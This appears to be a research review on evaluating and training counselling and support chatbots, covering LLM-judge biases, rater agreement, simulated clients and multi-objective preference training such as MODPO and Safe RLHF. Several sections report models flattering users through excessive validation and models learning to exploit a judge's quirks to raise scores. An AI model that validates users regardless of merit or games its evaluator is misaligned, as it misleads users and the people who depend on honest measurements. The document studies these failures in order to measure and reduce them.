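Judges can favour a reply for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists several documented reasons, including the reply's position and length, and whether the judge itself wrote it. Some judges also favour replies from other models in their own family. The preference for a judge's own replies is hard to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, those replies may really be better.

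Chen and colleagues used models from three families to write the scripted replies, label the training data and evaluate the results. If one model both labels the data and evaluates the results, the trained model can learn to satisfy that judge's quirks, which will raise its scores even if its replies are no better.

Showing the two replies in random order, as Chen and colleagues did, stops position bias from consistently helping one model. But a judge that often picks whichever reply comes first will still make mistakes, which pull win-rates towards 0.5. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running every comparison in both orders and, if the verdict changes, declaring a tie or asking a person.

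Length bias may have affected the scores for Llama-3.1-8B, whose replies became 13% shorter after training against confrontation. A judge that favours longer replies would have scored the trained model lower on both attunement and persistence. Its attunement score rose slightly, so length bias can't explain the whole pattern, but it could explain some of the drop in persistence.

Beikzadeh and colleagues separated the roles less strictly, using GPT-5 both to rank the training replies and to judge the trained models. For the ranking, they gave it profiles based on a survey of people with mental health conditions and had it choose as those patients would. For the judging, they used 50 profiles that hadn't appeared in training. Half of the simulated patients saw the replies in one order and half in the other, which deals with position bias. But all 50 votes came from GPT-5, so a majority vote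 doesn't remove its biases, which the training had already optimised for.

### Quotations and agreement between judges

Raw agreement can look high by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa (κ):

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two raters agree on 80% of replies. If each calls half the replies good, chance agreement is 50% and κ is 0.6. If each calls 90% of them good, chance agreement is 82% and κ is about -0.1. Weighted κ, used for scales such as 0 to 3, penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

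Two judge models using Chen and colleagues' original rules had an agreement of only κ = 0.33 on whether a reply scored at least 2 for goal persistence. The preference pairs depend on that decision because it separates confrontation from collapse and good replies from capitulation. The models had trouble distinguishing a reply that drifts off the subject from one that quietly continues it. The researchers then required the judge to quote the words that continued the subject before giving a 2 or 3, and κ rose to 0.60.

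The two figures come from different sets of replies, so the new rule may not account for the whole increase. Agreement on attunement, whose rules hadn't changed, fell from 0.86 to 0.74 between the two sets, which suggests the second set wasn't simply easier to score.

Higher agreement also doesn't prove that the score measures the right thing. Two models can easily agree that a reply mentions drinking, but it is harder to judge whether the mention would keep a real client thinking about drinking less, and a quotation doesn't show this.

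### What the human coders disagreed about

Three coders with two years of counselling training scored 96 replies without knowing the replies' source. The table shows weighted κ for each pair of coders and for the judge against the coders' median score.

| Raters compared | Goal persistence | Attunement |
|---|---|---|
| Coders 1 and 2 | -0.18 | 0.29 |
| Coders 1 and 3 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Coders 2 and 3 | -0.08 | 0.41 |
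| Average of the three pairs | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Judge and the coders' median | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Most of the disagreement about goal persistence comes from coder 2, who gave high marks to replies that pushed the client. Coders 1 and 3 agreed about as well as the two judge models did on the main decision. Three coders are too few to show how common coder 2's reading of the rules is among counsellors, so it may not be a misreading.

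Annotators in this field can agree more closely than this. For *Beyond Reflection* (2026), two crowdworkers labelled the strategies counsellors used in text conversations and reached a κ of 0.67. Naming what a counsellor did is probably easier than judging whether a reply keeps a client's goal in view.

The effect of the judge's errors on the main finding depends on whether they are random. The coders also compared 50 pairs of replies, and their majority agreed with the judge on 76% of the pairs with a winner for goal persistence (71% for attunement). After training against confrontation, Qwen3-8B won 38% of the comparisons with a winner. If the coders' majority was right and the judge's errors were random, the true figure would be about 27%, so the measured 38% would understate the loss.

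Systematic errors are a bigger concern. If the judge, like coder 2, counts pushing as persistence, it will report a loss whenever a model stops pushing, even if the model still keeps the goal in view. The 76% agreement doesn't rule this out, because the coders may sometimes have made the same mistake. Chen and colleagues say they base their claims on shifts across many comparisons, not on any single rater's scores. Averaging reduces noise, but it doesn't show whether the judge counts pushing as persistence.

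It is therefore uncertain whether counselling supervisors would see the same loss of persistence. A better test would be to ask experienced supervisors to compare the original and trained models' replies, with instructions to ignore pushiness.

### Clinicians' checks of therapy models

Beikzadeh and colleagues asked six licensed clinicians to compare pairs of replies to 100 patient questions, one from the starting model and one from a model trained on several therapeutic goals and safety. The clinicians could also call a tie. Fleiss' κ, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.184 for safety and 0.048 for overall preference, where the clinicians agreed barely more than chance would predict.

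The researchers measured how often the judge agreed with the clinicians' majority and, as a benchmark, how often each clinician agreed with the majority of the other five. On safety, the goal where mistakes matter most, the judge was somewhat less reliable than a typical clinician. It agreed with the majority on 71.6% of the questions that had a winner, while individual clinicians averaged 80.0%.

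On overall preference, the judge chose the trained model every time, so its κ was zero. It scored 70.3%, against 65.5% for the clinicians, but any rule that always picked the trained model would have scored the same. The figures imply that the clinicians' majority preferred the trained model on 64 of about 91 questions and the starting model on the other 27. The judge correctly favoured the trained model overall but greatly exaggerated the margin.

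The clinicians' combined verdict is still meaningful despite their low κ, because a split of 64 to 27 would be very unlikely if they had no real preference. They agreed on which model was better overall, but not reliably on which reply was better for a particular patient.

More specific questions seem to produce better agreement. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested replies to people in a suicide or self-harm crisis. For each conversation, a clinician approved a list of yes-or-no criteria, each describing one thing a good reply should do. Three clinicians applied these criteria to 75 conversations and agreed with each other at an average κ of 0.64. A panel of three judge models agreed with the clinicians at 0.73. The panel's majority vote smooths out individual errors, so Rein and colleagues don't conclude that it is more expert than the clinicians. Breaking attunement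 or persistence into similar criteria could help in motivational interviewing, but the criteria would still have to define the difference between pursuing a goal and pushing.

### Human replies as a baseline for validation

Measuring excessive validation requires some idea of how much is normal. A reply that calls a user's feelings understandable may be flattering or simply kind. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, use human replies to the same message as the baseline. For a set of prompts $P$, a model's score is

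$$S = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[s_{\text{model}}(p) - s_{\text{human}}(p)\right]$$

where $s$ is 1 if the reply validates the user and 0 if it doesn't. On 3,027 requests for advice, 11 models validated the user in 72% of their replies on average, compared with 22% for people, which gives a score of 0.50. Separate scores cover vague advice and uncritical acceptance of the user's framing.

A score of zero means that a model validates users as often as people do, so a negative score can indicate overcorrection. When Cheng and colleagues told models to be less validating, scores fell below zero because the models stopped affirming users even where people would have. A count of validating replies alone would have made this look like a complete success.

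The labels are fairly reliable. Three expert annotators reached a Fleiss' κ of at least 0.70 after a practice round, and GPT-4o, which served as the judge, agreed with their majority label at a κ of at least 0.65. The human baseline is more debatable. Some of the replies come from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and top-voted comments there may be blunter than a friend or counsellor would be. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that these replies reflect particular, mostly Western norms, and they don't treat human behaviour as the ideal.

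They therefore added a test that depends less on forum norms. They took 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit users had sided with the poster, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's point of view. On average, models told both people that they were not in the wrong in 48% of conflicts. This is strong evidence that the models' verdicts depend on who is asking. But the test assumes that people would be more consistent, and someone who heard only the second version might also sympathise with the teller.

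### Single replies, whole sessions and client outcomes

*Mind Companion* (Kamber, Brogna and colleagues, 2026) found that both a judge and 11 psychotherapists rated GPT-5.2's replies above those of human therapists in real sessions. The raters saw isolated replies, so the result can't show whether the model would have led a better session.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested this more directly with simulated smokers in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026). Ordinary simulated clients had their full profiles available from the start. Stricter clients resisted pressure and revealed their reasons for quitting only when the counsellor drew them out. Three AI counsellors each spoke with 83 clients of each kind. One deliberately argued with clients, one followed general motivational interviewing instructions, and the third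 followed those instructions with added guidance based on the client's current stage. A model rated the sessions from 1 to 5 using the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code.

| Counsellor | Type of client | Overall MITI score | Empathy | Clients who committed to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | Ordinary | 2.19 | 1.93 | 89% |
| Confrontational | Stricter | 1.05 | 1.16 | 0% |
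| General MI | Ordinary | 4.70 | 4.69 | 94% |
| General MI | Stricter | 3.81 | 4.45 | 23% |
| MI with stage guidance | Ordinary | 4.44 | 4.31 | 100% |
| MI with stage guidance | Stricter | 4.37 | 4.16 | 99% |

With the stricter clients, the general MI counsellor scored higher for empathy than the guided one, but far fewer of its clients committed to change. A test of empathy alone would have ranked the less effective counsellor first. The ordinary clients were so compliant that even the confrontational counsellor succeeded 89% of the time, so simulations with such clients can make bad counselling look effective.

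We can infer little about real smokers from the size of the gap. Zhu and colleagues built motivational interviewing (MI) theory into the stricter simulated clients' rules, and the guided counsellor received the same signals that controlled those clients. A single model also played every client and counsellor and assigned the MITI scores. With the general MI counsellor, the stricter clients invented facts in 47% of their turns, compared with 7% for real people.

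Other comparisons suggest that short tests are informative but incomplete. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), the average score of separate exchanges closely tracked the score of the whole conversation, but that average included every exchange, even late ones. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), models' scores on single requests and longer conversations had a rank correlation of 0.73, but one model fell from third place to eighth.

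Rein and colleagues' models met 74.2% of the weighted criteria in single-turn conversations and 68.5% in longer ones. The two sets contain different conversations, so length may not be the cause of the difference. Nearly all the longer ones had only three user messages, and the judges graded only the final reply. In a separate set of adversarial conversations, each with about 40 exchanges, testers recorded at least one violation in 18 of the 20, most commonly sycophancy.

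Chen and colleagues also could not measure whether a model's small concessions build up over a conversation, because each of the 142 replies in their test followed a transcript of a human counsellor rather than the model's own earlier replies.

Scoring whole sessions doesn't remove the disagreement between experts. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) had four psychologists rate simulated therapy sessions. The correlations between pairs of psychologists' rankings ranged from 0.12 to 0.39, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The judge's correlation with their average was 0.38. The judge gave all 12 models in the main test average scores below 4 out of 6, and the models did worse in longer conversations.

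The largest gap in the measurements is client outcomes. Beikzadeh and colleagues didn't measure symptoms or whether people stayed in treatment, and Zhu and colleagues caution that success with simulated clients doesn't show clinical effectiveness. To find out whether lost persistence harms clients, researchers would have to randomly assign people to the original or the trained model and track their drinking or smoking. Chen and colleagues say their own models aren't fit for clinical use, so such a trial would have to start with safer ones.

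## Which training methods improve one goal without giving up another?

Several methods have improved models on two goals at once, mostly when the goals seldom conflicted or the starting model was weak at one of them. When goals often conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness do, the methods mainly let developers choose a balance, though some reach better balances than others. In the main test on therapy dialogue, multi-objective DPO (MODPO) produced a model that was more empathetic and safer than one made by averaging the weights of single-goal models. But the MODPO model was much less empathetic than a model trained for empathy alone.

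*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) gives the standard test for whether a method improves a trade-off. One model Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. A method pushes the frontier outward if its models dominate the models that simpler methods produce from the same data and starting model. Beating the starting model on both goals is weaker evidence, because that model may have been well inside the frontier.

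### Mixing pairs or losses

The simplest approach is to combine the preference pairs for both goals in one dataset, or to minimise a weighted sum of the two goals' losses. But if the goals favour opposite replies in the same pair and have equal weights, their gradients cancel exactly at the start of training, so the model learns nothing from that pair. In the motivational interviewing study, changing the mix of rejected replies shifted the balance between persistence and attunement but never clearly improved both.

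*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) changes how training combines the updates for each goal. Adding them together can produce a step that helps one goal and harms another, so the method adjusts each step to reduce the conflict while respecting weights chosen by the user. It provably approaches a point where no small change to the model would improve every goal, though larger changes could still produce a much better model. The paper reports better trade-offs than other methods without reward models on summarisation and safety tasks.

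### Averaging the weights of single-goal models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one model per goal and average the models' parameters:

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_2$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters of the two single-goal models, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Developers can try many values of $\alpha$ without retraining.

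The method assumes that, on each goal, an averaged model scores at least the average of the two models' scores. If the single-goal models score 8 and 4 for warmth, an equal blend should score at least 6. It also assumes that the blends lie on the Pareto frontier for that training procedure. Neither assumption holds for arbitrary neural networks, but both are plausible here because the two models start from the same pre-trained model and stay fairly close to it.

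In summarisation tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, the blends did about as well as models trained separately on weighted rewards, scoring slightly worse on news articles and slightly better on Reddit posts. Rame and colleagues also tested a conversational assistant, but that was an easier case because all its reward models judged whether an answer was adequate, so the goals were unlikely to conflict.

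Weight averaging has done worse when goals conflict. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) compared methods by hypervolume, the size of the region that a method's models dominate. For helpfulness and harmlessness, weight averaging scored 0.68 and the paper's method scored 1.98. With humour as a third goal, the scores were 1.82 and 5.84.

### Maximising one goal under a limit on another

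Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, turn harmlessness into a limit. Crowdworkers ranked replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked a reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. A reward model learned to score helpfulness, and a cost model learned to give harmful replies positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. Training then solves

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

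where $R$ is the reward, $C$ is the cost, and the developer sets $d$. A larger $d$ makes the limit stricter.

Training maximises the reward minus a weighted cost, $R - \lambda C$, and raises the multiplier $\lambda$ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. Suppose a detailed reply has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, while a cautious reply has a reward of 1 and a cost of -1. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the detailed reply scores 1.8 and the cautious reply 1.2. If the average cost then exceeds the limit and $\lambda$ rises to 0.8, the detailed reply scores 1.2 and the cautious reply 1.8.

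The limit sets the target point on the frontier, and the multiplier adjusts the weighting to reach it. Dai and colleagues report that this balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than a fixed weighting. After three rounds of training, human evaluators also found their model more helpful and less harmful than the original Alpaca-7B. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the limit, because the rounds also added new labels and, from the second round, new prompts written to provoke harmful replies.

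The limit also applies only to the average cost. If 90 replies have a cost of -1 and 10 have a cost of 5, the average is -0.4, so the model meets a limit of zero even though a tenth of its replies are harmful. Dai and colleagues wanted a limit on every reply but found that hard to enforce with reinforcement learning.

Later work tries to make the limit more dependable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets the limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two constrained algorithms converge to the best solution without a separate reward model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every version of the model that runs during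 training to meet the limits, including the altered versions used to collect feedback. These guarantees can't cover harms that the people giving feedback fail to notice.

### Deriving the MODPO loss

MODPO trains on preference pairs for one goal and uses a reward model for the other. Suppose the pairs show which reply is more empathetic, with hidden score $r_1$, and a reward model gives each reply a safety score $r_2$. The developer wants the best model for a weighted sum of the two:

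$$r(y) = \alpha\,r_1(y) + (1-\alpha)\,r_2(y)$$

As in ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO), the best model under the RLHF objective reveals the reward it maximises. With $d(y)$ as the log-ratio of a reply's new probability to its old one,

$$\alpha\,r_1(y) + (1-\alpha)\,r_2(y) = \beta\,d(y) + c$$

where $c$ is the same for every reply to a given conversation. Solving for the empathy score gives

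$$r_1(y) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\big[\beta\,d(y) - (1-\alpha)\,r_2(y) + c\big]$$

The empathy labels depend on the difference between two empathy scores, so $c$ cancels. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(z), \qquad z = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big[\beta\,\big(d(y_w) - d(y_l)\big) - (1-\alpha)\,s\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the chosen reply's safety score minus the rejected reply's. Zhou and colleagues' published code has the same signs and adds only two lines to DPO. If all the weight is on empathy ($\alpha = 1$), the safety term disappears and the loss is ordinary DPO.

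The minus sign before the safety term may look wrong, since it gives a safer chosen reply a higher loss. But a higher loss means a stronger push towards that reply. Each update is proportional to $\sigma(-z)$, multiplied by $\beta/\alpha$. At the start of training both log-ratios are zero, so with equal weights $z$ is simply $-s$:

| Chosen reply compared with the rejected one | $z$ | Loss | Initial weight on the update |
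|---|---|---|---|
| Less safe by 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Equally safe | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Safer by 0.8 | -0.8 | 1.17 | 0.69 |

The factor $\beta/\alpha$ is $2\beta$ in every row, so training pushes the model more than twice as hard when the more empathetic reply is also the safer one.

For each labelled pair, MODPO raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, but less strongly when the chosen reply is less safe. Training can favour the safer reply over the one most labellers chose only if labellers disagree. Suppose reply A is less safe than reply B by 0.8, and 60% of labellers find A more empathetic. The labels for A have a total weight of 0.6 × 0.31 = 0.19, and those for B have 0.4 × 0.69 = 0.28, so training favours B. If every labeller preferred A, training would favour A, whatever its safety score.

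Most datasets have only one label for each pair, so MODPO relies on the model to generalise from similar pairs. MODPO also relies on an accurate safety score and assumes that a gain in one goal can make up for a loss in another. As in ordinary DPO, training can also make the chosen reply less likely.

Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, using public reward models both to label the training pairs and to grade the results. MODPO's frontier lay outside those of weight averaging and loss mixing at two settings of β, which is fairly direct evidence that it can improve one goal without giving up the other. It performed about as well as RLHF on weighted rewards, but training each model took 4.0 GPU-hours instead of 13.8. The researchers suggest that loss mixing did worse partly because it learns from two noisy sets of labels at once. They did no human evaluation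 and didn't test multi-turn conversations.

### When MODPO improves both goals

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, asked whether developers can predict when MODPO will improve both goals. They paired helpfulness with seven other qualities and measured how often the labels for the two goals favoured different replies. They then trained models at several weights and compared them with the starting model. The first five rows of the table use data from HelpSteer, which people labelled, and the last three use data from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled.

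| Goal paired with helpfulness | Pairs in conflict | Weights on helpfulness at which both goals improved |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3% | All |
| Coherence | 7% | All |
| Complexity | 20% | Two of five |
| Greater length | 23% | 0.9 only |
| Conciseness | 77% | None |
| Instruction-following | 16% | None |
| Honesty | 18% | None |
| Truthfulness | 19% | None |

The conflict rate predicted the outcome well for the human labels. But the clearest successes were also the easiest to achieve. Helpfulness and correctness scores had a correlation of 0.98 before training, so improving one would almost certainly have improved the other.

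The GPT-4 results may not show a real conflict between the two goals. The trained models behind these results wrote up to about 970 words per reply, and over 95% of their replies repeated phrases. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated new replies with settings that discourage repetition, length fell by 59% on average and scores for both goals rose. The same reward model scored both versions, so it is unclear how much the replies improved.

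In a separate test on helpfulness and harmlessness, putting more weight on helpfulness in MODPO made the models more helpful but less safe, and no model was best on both.

### A test in therapy dialogue

Beikzadeh and colleagues (February 2026) made the fullest comparison in a counselling setting. They first surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental health disorder in the previous two years, 124 of them university students and the rest recruited online. Empathy was the top priority for 62.7%, but average ratings for all five qualities were close, from 4.16 to 4.35 out of 5. The researchers added safety as a clinical requirement.

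The starting model, Mistral-7B, wrote five replies to each of 2,379 posts from mental health forums on Reddit. GPT-5, playing patients based on 100 of the survey responses, ranked each post's replies separately for each quality. The best and worst replies in each ranking became a preference pair.

In the test, 50 other simulated patients compared seven models' replies to 600 new questions. The table gives the average win-rates of all the models except the starting model and GPT-4o.

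| Training | Empathy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on empathy alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| MODPO with equal weights | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| Joint loss | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Weight averaging | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on empathetic replies | 20.9% | 44.8% |

Beikzadeh and colleagues propose a joint loss that takes a separate preference pair for each goal, adds the weighted log-ratio gaps, and applies a single logistic function to the sum.

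MODPO did better than weight averaging on both empathy and safety. It also did better than the joint loss on empathy, with no significant difference in safety. These results support the view that MODPO can improve one goal without giving up the other, relative to simpler methods. Compared with DPO trained on empathy alone, however, MODPO scored 16 points lower on empathy and 15 points higher on safety.

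The table reports each method at only one setting, so the test can't show whether combining the single-goal models in different proportions would have come closer to MODPO. Averaging them equally may put the combined model at a disadvantage, because if the updates for empathy and safety change largely unrelated parameters, averaging keeps only about half of each update.

The percentages also depend on which models were compared. If the researchers had added a very unsafe model that MODPO beat 90% of the time, MODPO's average for safety would have risen from 62.6% to 66.5% without any change to MODPO itself. The model trained for empathy averaged only 47.8% on safety, but it still ranked fourth of the seven, ahead of the starting model. Its training improved safety less than MODPO did, which is a milder trade-off than making the model less safe.

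Adding more goals weakened the result for safety. With empathy and safety as its only goals, MODPO won 69.8% of its safety comparisons with the starting model and lost 29.7%. The researchers then trained three models on four or five conversational goals plus safety. These models averaged 51.8% to 53.7% for safety, compared with 46.8% for the starting model. Their advantage was no longer statistically significant. These averages come from a smaller group of four models, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier table.

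Beikzadeh and colleagues suggest that the extra goals spread the optimisation more thinly. A weighted sum makes this likely, because the weights add up to one. With equal weights, going from two goals to six would cut safety's share from a half to a sixth. They say that safety must remain a "hard constraint" and that their objective prevents models from gaining preference at safety's expense. But in a weighted sum, enough extra empathy can outweigh a loss of safety. A limit like the one in Safe RLHF would fit their stated aim better.

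According to Beikzadeh and colleagues' project page, the simulated patients preferred the model trained on all five survey goals to the starting model overall 99.3% of the time, a much wider margin than the clinicians gave it. They preferred it to a model trained on general principles of conversation, such as relevance and clarity, 65.5% of the time. But the patient profiles listed how much each person valued empathy, autonomy and the other survey goals, which may have biased GPT-5 towards the model trained on those goals.

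### Choosing pairs by their weakest goal

A weighted sum can reward a reply that excels at one goal and fails at the other. In *MINT*, Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by changing how they choose the preference pairs for ordinary DPO. The model writes eight replies, and a judge scores each from 0 to 1 for practical help and for emotional quality. They rank the replies by the lower of the two scores, then use the highest-ranked as the chosen reply and the lowest-ranked as the rejected one.

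Suppose one reply scores 0.9 for emotional quality and 0.3 for help, while another scores 0.6 and 0.5. The first has the higher average (0.6 against 0.55), but the second ranks higher because its weaker score is higher (0.5 against 0.3). Scoring each reply this way also helps detect a model that alternates between warm, useless replies and cold, useful ones, which can look balanced when scores are averaged over many replies.

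On held-out emotional support conversations, training raised the average score for help from 0.53 to 0.72 and for emotional quality from 0.47 to 0.71. The first score in each pair is for Llama-3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on support conversations. Tu and colleagues also had the models hold whole conversations with a simulated user, and those results were less favourable. The table shows the average of each reply's lower score.

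| Model | First reply | All replies, up to ten per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| After SFT | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| After SFT and MINT | 0.54 | 0.29 |

SFT made the model much worse over whole conversations, and MINT then reversed most of the decline. The original model was warm but slow to offer help, and it had caught up by the fifth reply. In price negotiations with a stronger starting model, MINT's advantage was 0.077 on the first reply but only 0.001 over eight replies. Tu and colleagues conclude that MINT helps most when the starting model is badly unbalanced.

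The experiments include no model trained on pairs ranked by the average score, so they don't show that ranking by the weaker score caused the gains. The lowest-ranked reply may be poor on both goals, and training against such replies could improve both under either ranking rule. The same 8-billion-parameter judge chose the training pairs and graded the results, so some of the gain may reflect its biases. MINT therefore offers good evidence that DPO can correct an unbalanced model, but little evidence that it pushes the frontier further out than a weighted sum would.

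### Choosing which conflicting pairs to label

Labelling every pair for every goal is expensive, and some researchers discard pairs on which the goals conflict. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) argues that this throws away useful information. Its method, OGC-DPO, decides separately for each pair and goal whether a label is worth buying.

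The method favours labels that would probably contradict the model's current preference and move its parameters in a direction that earlier labels for the same goal haven't covered. Suppose the model prefers reply A to reply B with a probability of 0.7. One small estimator predicts a 75% chance that the helpfulness label will favour A, and another predicts a 20% chance that the harmlessness label will. The helpfulness label would probably confirm the model's preference, so the method is more likely to collect the harmlessness label.

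Conflicting pairs tend to score highly because the model's preference can't match the estimates for both goals. If the estimators predict 80% for one goal and 20% for the other, the model's preference must differ from at least one of them by 30 percentage points or more. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, at least half of the pairs the method selected were conflicting.

The researchers tested three models on three datasets, collecting 1,800 labels each time. Excluding conflicting pairs lowered the average reward in all nine combinations. The full method also had a higher average reward than random selection and two other selection methods in all nine, though many of the differences were tiny.

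An average can rise while one goal falls, however. For the dataset with only two goals, helpfulness and harmlessness, the published averages and lowest scores are enough to work out both goals' scores:

| Model | Random selection: weaker goal / stronger goal | OGC-DPO: weaker goal / stronger goal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.43 / 13.31 | 6.74 / 14.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.79 / 12.75 | 7.66 / 9.76 |
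| Gemma-3-4B | 8.54 / 10.30 | 9.13 / 10.19 |

On Qwen3.5-9B, both scores rose with the same number of labels, which looks like an improvement in the trade-off itself. On Llama-3.2-3B, the weaker score doubled but the stronger one fell by 3 points, so much of the change was a shift in balance between the two goals. Gemma-3-4B shifted slightly in the same way. Public reward models supplied the labels and scored the results, so Vu and colleagues leave open whether human labels would give the same benefit.

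### Who sets the balance

All of these methods require someone to decide how to weigh one goal against another, but the form and timing of that decision vary.

| Method | What sets the balance | When |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing pairs or losses | The share of pairs, or the weight on each loss | Before training |
| Weight averaging | The proportions of the blend | After training |
| Safe RLHF | The limit on harm | Before training |
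| MODPO | The weights and the scale of the reward scores | Before training, with a new model for each setting |
| MINT | The judge's scoring scales | Before training |

The scale of each objective's scores affects the trade-off as much as the weights do. Doubling every safety score in MODPO has the same effect on the weighted sum as doubling the weight on safety. MINT has no weights, but its rule counts a help score of 0.5 the same as an emotional quality score of 0.5, and the judge's instructions determine what those scores mean.

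So far, researchers have made most of these choices. Beikzadeh and colleagues asked people with mental health conditions what they valued and used the answers to choose the goals and build the simulated patients. But the researchers decided themselves to weight empathy and safety equally in their main comparison. Vu and colleagues also gave all goals equal weight when updating the model.

Some methods could let users choose the trade-off. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, a single model takes the desired weights from its prompt and reaches a frontier comparable to that of separately trained models. Tsoi and Dönmez argue that the people affected should decide which trade-offs a system offers. They also warn that a user could raise the weight on helpfulness to get less safe replies, so developers may want to combine adjustable weights with a fixed limit on harm.

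## Can better-designed preference pairs reduce the conflict in counselling and support models?

Better-designed pairs can reduce the conflict somewhat. In emotional support, separating the choice of strategy from the wording made models more empathetic and less prone to overusing certain strategies, though a judge model rated them slightly less helpful. Other designs tend to protect only the qualities that their pairs or scores cover. None of these studies tested whether better pairs let a counselling model confront clients less without becoming less persistent.

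In an early design for preference pairs, *EmPO* (Sotolar, Formanek and colleagues, 2024) used a person's real reply as the chosen one and a reply from a different conversation, about the opposite emotion, as the rejected one. The rejected reply usually gets the topic wrong as well as the tone, so a model can tell the two apart without learning much about empathy. Automatic empathy scores improved, but human raters preferred the model as it was before this training, when its replies were more than twice as long. When the researchers limited that earlier model to shorter replies, the raters slightly preferred the trained one.

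### Separating strategy from wording

*DecoupledESC* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses conversations in which trained supporters help people in distress. Each supporter's turn has one of eight strategy labels, such as asking a question, reflecting feelings or making a suggestion. A model can choose the wrong strategy. In one example, someone asked whether the supporter did anything to stay motivated, and the model chose to ask a question instead of talking about itself. A model can also choose a suitable strategy but carry it out badly, for example with a stock phrase of sympathy.

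A rejected reply may therefore use the right strategy in poor words, or the wrong strategy in good words. Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) then penalises the good part along with the bad. The formula supports this more clearly in one case than in the other. If a model names its strategy $s$ before writing the reply $a$, the log-ratio splits into two parts:

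$$d(s,a) = d(s) + d(a\mid s)$$

When both replies use the same strategy, $d(s)$ cancels, so DPO doesn't penalise the strategy directly. It can still do so indirectly, because the same parameters produce the strategy and the words. When the strategies differ, the $d(s)$ terms don't cancel, and training lowers the probability of the rejected reply's words even if they were good.

The proposed remedy uses two models. A planner reads the conversation and selects a strategy, and its preference pairs contain only strategy names. A writer receives the conversation and the strategy, and both replies in each of its pairs follow that strategy. The chosen reply comes from the human supporter, while the rejected one comes from a model and lacks empathy, tries to change the mood too early or sounds like a template. The researchers collected 21,370 pairs for planning and 11,887 for writing.

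To measure favouritism, they estimated a preference $p_i$ for each strategy from how often the model chose it when the human supporter had used another. A value near 1 is neutral. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), for instance, Qwen2.5-7B asked 135 questions in one sample where the supporters had asked 110, which gave a preference of 1.41. Preference bias is the standard deviation across the $N$ strategies, so zero means no favourites:

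$$B = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-\bar p)^2}$$

The table shows preference bias, then a judge model's empathy rating out of 5. The first four rows are for a single model that handles both tasks.

| Rejected replies used in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong strategy in poor words | 0.26 / 2.34 | 0.22 / 2.38 |
| The same, plus right strategy in poor words | 0.30 / 2.53 | 0.29 / 2.45 |
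| The same as the first row, plus wrong strategy in good words | 0.29 / 2.17 | 0.22 / 2.22 |
| All three kinds | 0.30 / 2.36 | 0.28 / 2.41 |
| Separate planner and writer | 0.22 / 2.54 | 0.15 / 2.64 |

Adding replies with the right strategy in poor words made the single model more empathetic but more biased in its strategies. Adding replies with the wrong strategy in good words made it less empathetic. The separate models did best on both measures.

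Leaving out the mixed pairs, without adding a second model, achieved about half of the reduction in bias but didn't improve empathy, so separating the tasks seems to have a further benefit. Part of that benefit may come from having two trained models instead of one, since the separate models were less biased than the single one even before preference training.

The judge rated the separate models slightly lower for helpfulness than the single model trained on all three kinds of pair (2.02 against 2.23 for Qwen, and 2.17 against 2.28 for Llama). But three psychology experts who compared 100 replies from the two Llama systems preferred the separate models on helpfulness as well as empathy. A model that checked the replies for psychological errors still found them in 73%, down from about 80% after SFT.

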